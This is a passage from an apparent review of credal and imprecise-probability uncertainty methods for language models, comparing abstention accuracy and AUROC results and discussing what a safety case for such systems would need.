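The experiments used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In CoQA, the questions are about a passage, while TriviaQA asks for facts, with or without a passage. These are the accuracies in percent after each method refused the 20% of questions it found most uncertain:

| Model | Uncertainty score | CoQA | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage |
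|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Semantic entropy | 77.5 | 72.5 | 75.0 |
| | Entropy of averaged adapters | 84.5 | 92.0 | 83.5 |
| | CLLM | 85.0 | 91.5 | 84.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | Semantic entropy | 74.5 | 90.5 | 81.0 |
| | Entropy of averaged adapters | 84.0 | 94.0 | 85.0 |
| | CLLM | 84.5 | 92.0 | 86.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Semantic entropy | 77.0 | 79.0 | 62.0 |
| | Entropy of averaged adapters | 74.3 | 90.5 | 66.0 |
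| | CLLM | 82.5 | 86.0 | 62.0 |

The paper's headline gain of 19 percentage points over semantic entropy is for Gemma on TriviaQA with the passage. On the same questions, the plain entropy of the averaged adapters did slightly better than CLLM. Semantic entropy used the original model without adapters, so much of the gain probably comes from the extra training. CLLM did better than the averaged adapters in five of the nine cases and worse in four. Each case had 200 answered questions, so a difference of 0.5 points is one question.

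In some tests, plain entropy was also as good as CLLM at detecting wrong answers. On TriviaQA with the passage, the entropy of the original Gemma model and CLLM's lower probability both had an AUROC of 0.850, meaning an 85% chance that a wrong answer is scored as more uncertain than a right one. On the two multiple-choice datasets, the averaged adapters' entropy was ahead by 0.002 and 0.004. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) similarly found that the highest output probability was a surprisingly robust predictor of language model errors. Adding an estimate of the question's ambiguity improved error prediction further, which suggests that separating sources of uncertainty can help even without a credal set.

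CLLM's clearest advantage was in detecting passages that the researchers had replaced or altered so that the text no longer supported the answer. CLLM's AUROC for Gemma on TriviaQA was 0.882, compared with 0.683 for the averaged adapters' entropy and 0.723 for their mutual information. But with Qwen, mutual information did better than CLLM on this dataset.

The system also committed much less often when the passage was corrupted. The reported percentages for CoQA correspond to these numbers of committed answers, out of 250 questions with each kind of passage:

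| Model | Right, original passage | Wrong, original passage | Right, corrupted passage | Wrong, corrupted passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 114 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 96 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 70 | 7 | 6 | 13 |

The system abstained on most corrupted passages, but about two-thirds or more of the answers it did give were wrong, and it gave slightly more wrong answers than before. Some of these wrong answers may have been faithful to the corrupted passage.

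The system can also hold back too often. On TriviaQA with the original passage, Gemma's best answer was right 83% of the time, but the system committed to an answer on only 1.2% of questions. Because the adapters formatted their answers differently, most of the probability fell on answers that the system never wrote out. The system also took roughly 12 to 24 seconds per CoQA question, compared with 2 to 3 seconds for semantic entropy.

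### Asking a model for its own bounds

Users of commercial models often can't train adapters or see token probabilities. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) instead ask the model to state a lower and an upper probability for each candidate answer. Their uncertainty score is one minus the sum of the lower probabilities, so lower bounds of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 give a score of 0.2. In a second method, they ask for single probabilities five times and use the lowest and highest as bounds.

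They tested both methods on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, with 200 questions per dataset and five repetitions. These are the AUROC scores for detecting wrong answers to questions with one correct answer:

| Method | GPT-5: MMLU-Pro | MAQA | AmbigQA | Gemini: MMLU-Pro | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.859 | 0.758 | 0.776 | 0.733 | 0.689 | 0.669 |
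| Stated bounds | 0.862 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.786 | 0.730 | 0.713 |
| Bounds from five runs | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.793 | 0.747 | 0.698 | 0.598 |

For GPT-5, stated bounds were hardly better than an ordinary confidence statement. For Gemini, they improved the score by 0.04 to 0.05.

An experiment with artificial letter puzzles gives better evidence that the bounds measure something different from confidence. Adding solved examples to the prompt reduced GPT-5 mini's errors and narrowed its intervals, but its ordinary confidence score still indicated high uncertainty. Making the examples noisier hardly changed the intervals. Yang and colleagues acknowledge they cannot fully verify their assumption that the model's stated uncertainty is approximately rational.

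### Sets of tokens and checks of single claims

In *Random-Set Large Language Models*, Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025) change a language model's output layer to predict belief functions. For Llama 2, the layer covers 32,000 tokens and 8,000 groups of similar tokens. After "Joe likes to play", it could assign all its belief to the group "baseball or basketball", which would represent ignorance about which word comes next rather than an even chance of each.

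The training loss doesn't encourage this distinction. Training on ordinary labels pushes the intervals towards zero width, as it does in credal deep ensembles, because the expected loss is lowest when the belief in each group equals the group's true probability.

The change raised Llama 2's accuracy on a multiple-choice dataset from 83.2% to 89.6%. When the researchers paired CoQA passages with the wrong questions, the average interval width rose from 0.13 to 0.28, but the standard model's entropy also rose, from 0.39 to 0.90. The two increases were similar relative to how much each score varied. Mubashar and colleagues did not compare their model with other uncertainty methods.

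Long answers can contain both true and false claims. *FactReasoner* (2025) splits an answer into separate claims, retrieves relevant texts and represents the logical relations between them in a probabilistic graph. It assessed factuality better than methods that only prompt a language model. The graph uses single probabilities. A logical credal network could use bounds instead, which might help when sources conflict, but this extension seems to be untested.

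### Variety in human and machine stories

Creative writing has no correct answer, so Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025), in *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, compare the variety of model outputs with that of human writing. They took 500 story prompts, each with ten human stories, and generated 100,000 stories with four models and five sampling methods. For each prompt, they measured how much the ten stories differed in meaning, vocabulary and grammar. They treat these three numbers as a point and call the smallest convex shape around the 500 points a credal set.

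The highest overlap between a model's shape and the human shape was 0.434 on a scale from 0 to 1, for Gemma-2B at a low sampling temperature. The shapes of models trained to follow instructions averaged 172% of the human shape's volume, compared with 49% for the other models.

The points in these shapes are diversity scores, not probability distributions, so the shapes are not credal sets in the usual sense. Their volume shows how much the variety of the stories changes from prompt to prompt, not how varied the stories are. If a model wrote ten very different stories for every prompt and got the same scores each time, its volume would be 0.

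Garces Arias and colleagues attribute 39% to 72% of the variation to the choice of sampling method and call this part epistemic. But the user chooses the sampling method, so this variation doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge. The study is more useful as a comparison of writing styles than as a test of uncertainty estimates.

### Medicine and driving

Medical diagnosis was an early application of credal classifiers. In 2003, Zaffalon, Wesnes and Petrini applied the naive credal classifier to diagnosing dementia from incomplete cognitive test results. The method suits this problem because it can leave a diagnosis open when the missing results could change it. Later medical studies tested credal methods on existing tissue images and doctors' ratings of skin conditions, while a study of palliative care used simulated data.

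In a thesis, Manchingal applied a random-set network to recognising the weather for autonomous racing. Manchingal calls this a deployment, but weather recognition is only one input to a driving system. Caprio and colleagues tested credal Bayesian deep learning on predicting the motion of cars and modelling blood glucose for an artificial pancreas, and reported better results than with an ensemble of Bayesian networks.

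These studies evaluated predictions. They do not show that a credal system has made decisions about patients or driven on public roads, so there is no record of how often such a system would cause harm.

### What a safety case needs

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It has to include how often the answers the system gives are wrong and how much evidence supports that figure. Ranking inputs by uncertainty is not enough, because a ranking can be perfect even when the system answers too many questions wrongly.

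In one CLLM test, a wrong answer was penalized four times as much as a right one was rewarded, so the system answered only if the lower probability was at least 0.8. With Llama, it answered 40 of the 250 CoQA questions (16%) and made no errors. But a system with a 7% error rate would also answer 40 questions in a row correctly about one time in 20. Showing with the same confidence that the error rate is below 1% would take about 300 answers without an error, or almost 1,900 questions at this refusal rate.

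The lower probability is not a safe substitute for a measured error rate. In the multiple-choice tests, the researchers grouped questions by predicted probability, and the observed accuracy fell within the average interval in 24 of 30 groups. In the other six, it was below the lower bound, so the system was overconfident. For Qwen on one dataset, the most confident group had a lower bound of 0.96, which implies that at most 4% of answers are wrong, but 6% were. Conformal calibration could guarantee average coverage, but only while new questions resemble the calibration data.

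The case also has to cover the shifts likely in use. With corrupted passages, the error rate among Gemma's committed answers rose from 4% to 67%, although the number of wrong answers hardly changed. Which figure matters depends on the use. A hospital that counts harmful errors per 1,000 questions would see little difference, while a doctor who trusts every committed answer would be misled by most of them. The CLLM paper acknowledges that its rule cannot detect mistakes all the adapters share, and warns against using the rule as the only check on correctness. Agreement among the adapters doesn't show that answering is appropriate either. Gemma committed on 97% of harmful requests and 38% of harmless ones, because the adapters agreed to refuse the harmful ones.

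A human reviewer or an automatic fallback has to handle the cases a model refuses. On CoQA, Gemma declined to answer 52% of questions with the original passages and 96% with corrupted ones, so a similar shift in the inputs could nearly double the reviewers' work just when the questions became harder. The list of surviving answers would help little, because it contained the right answer for only 28% of the corrupted passages. Reviewers would therefore need reliable evidence and enough time to use it. A moving car can't wait for a reviewer, so it needs an automatic fallback such as slowing down or stopping, and the safety case has to show that the fallback is safe in the conditions that trigger it.
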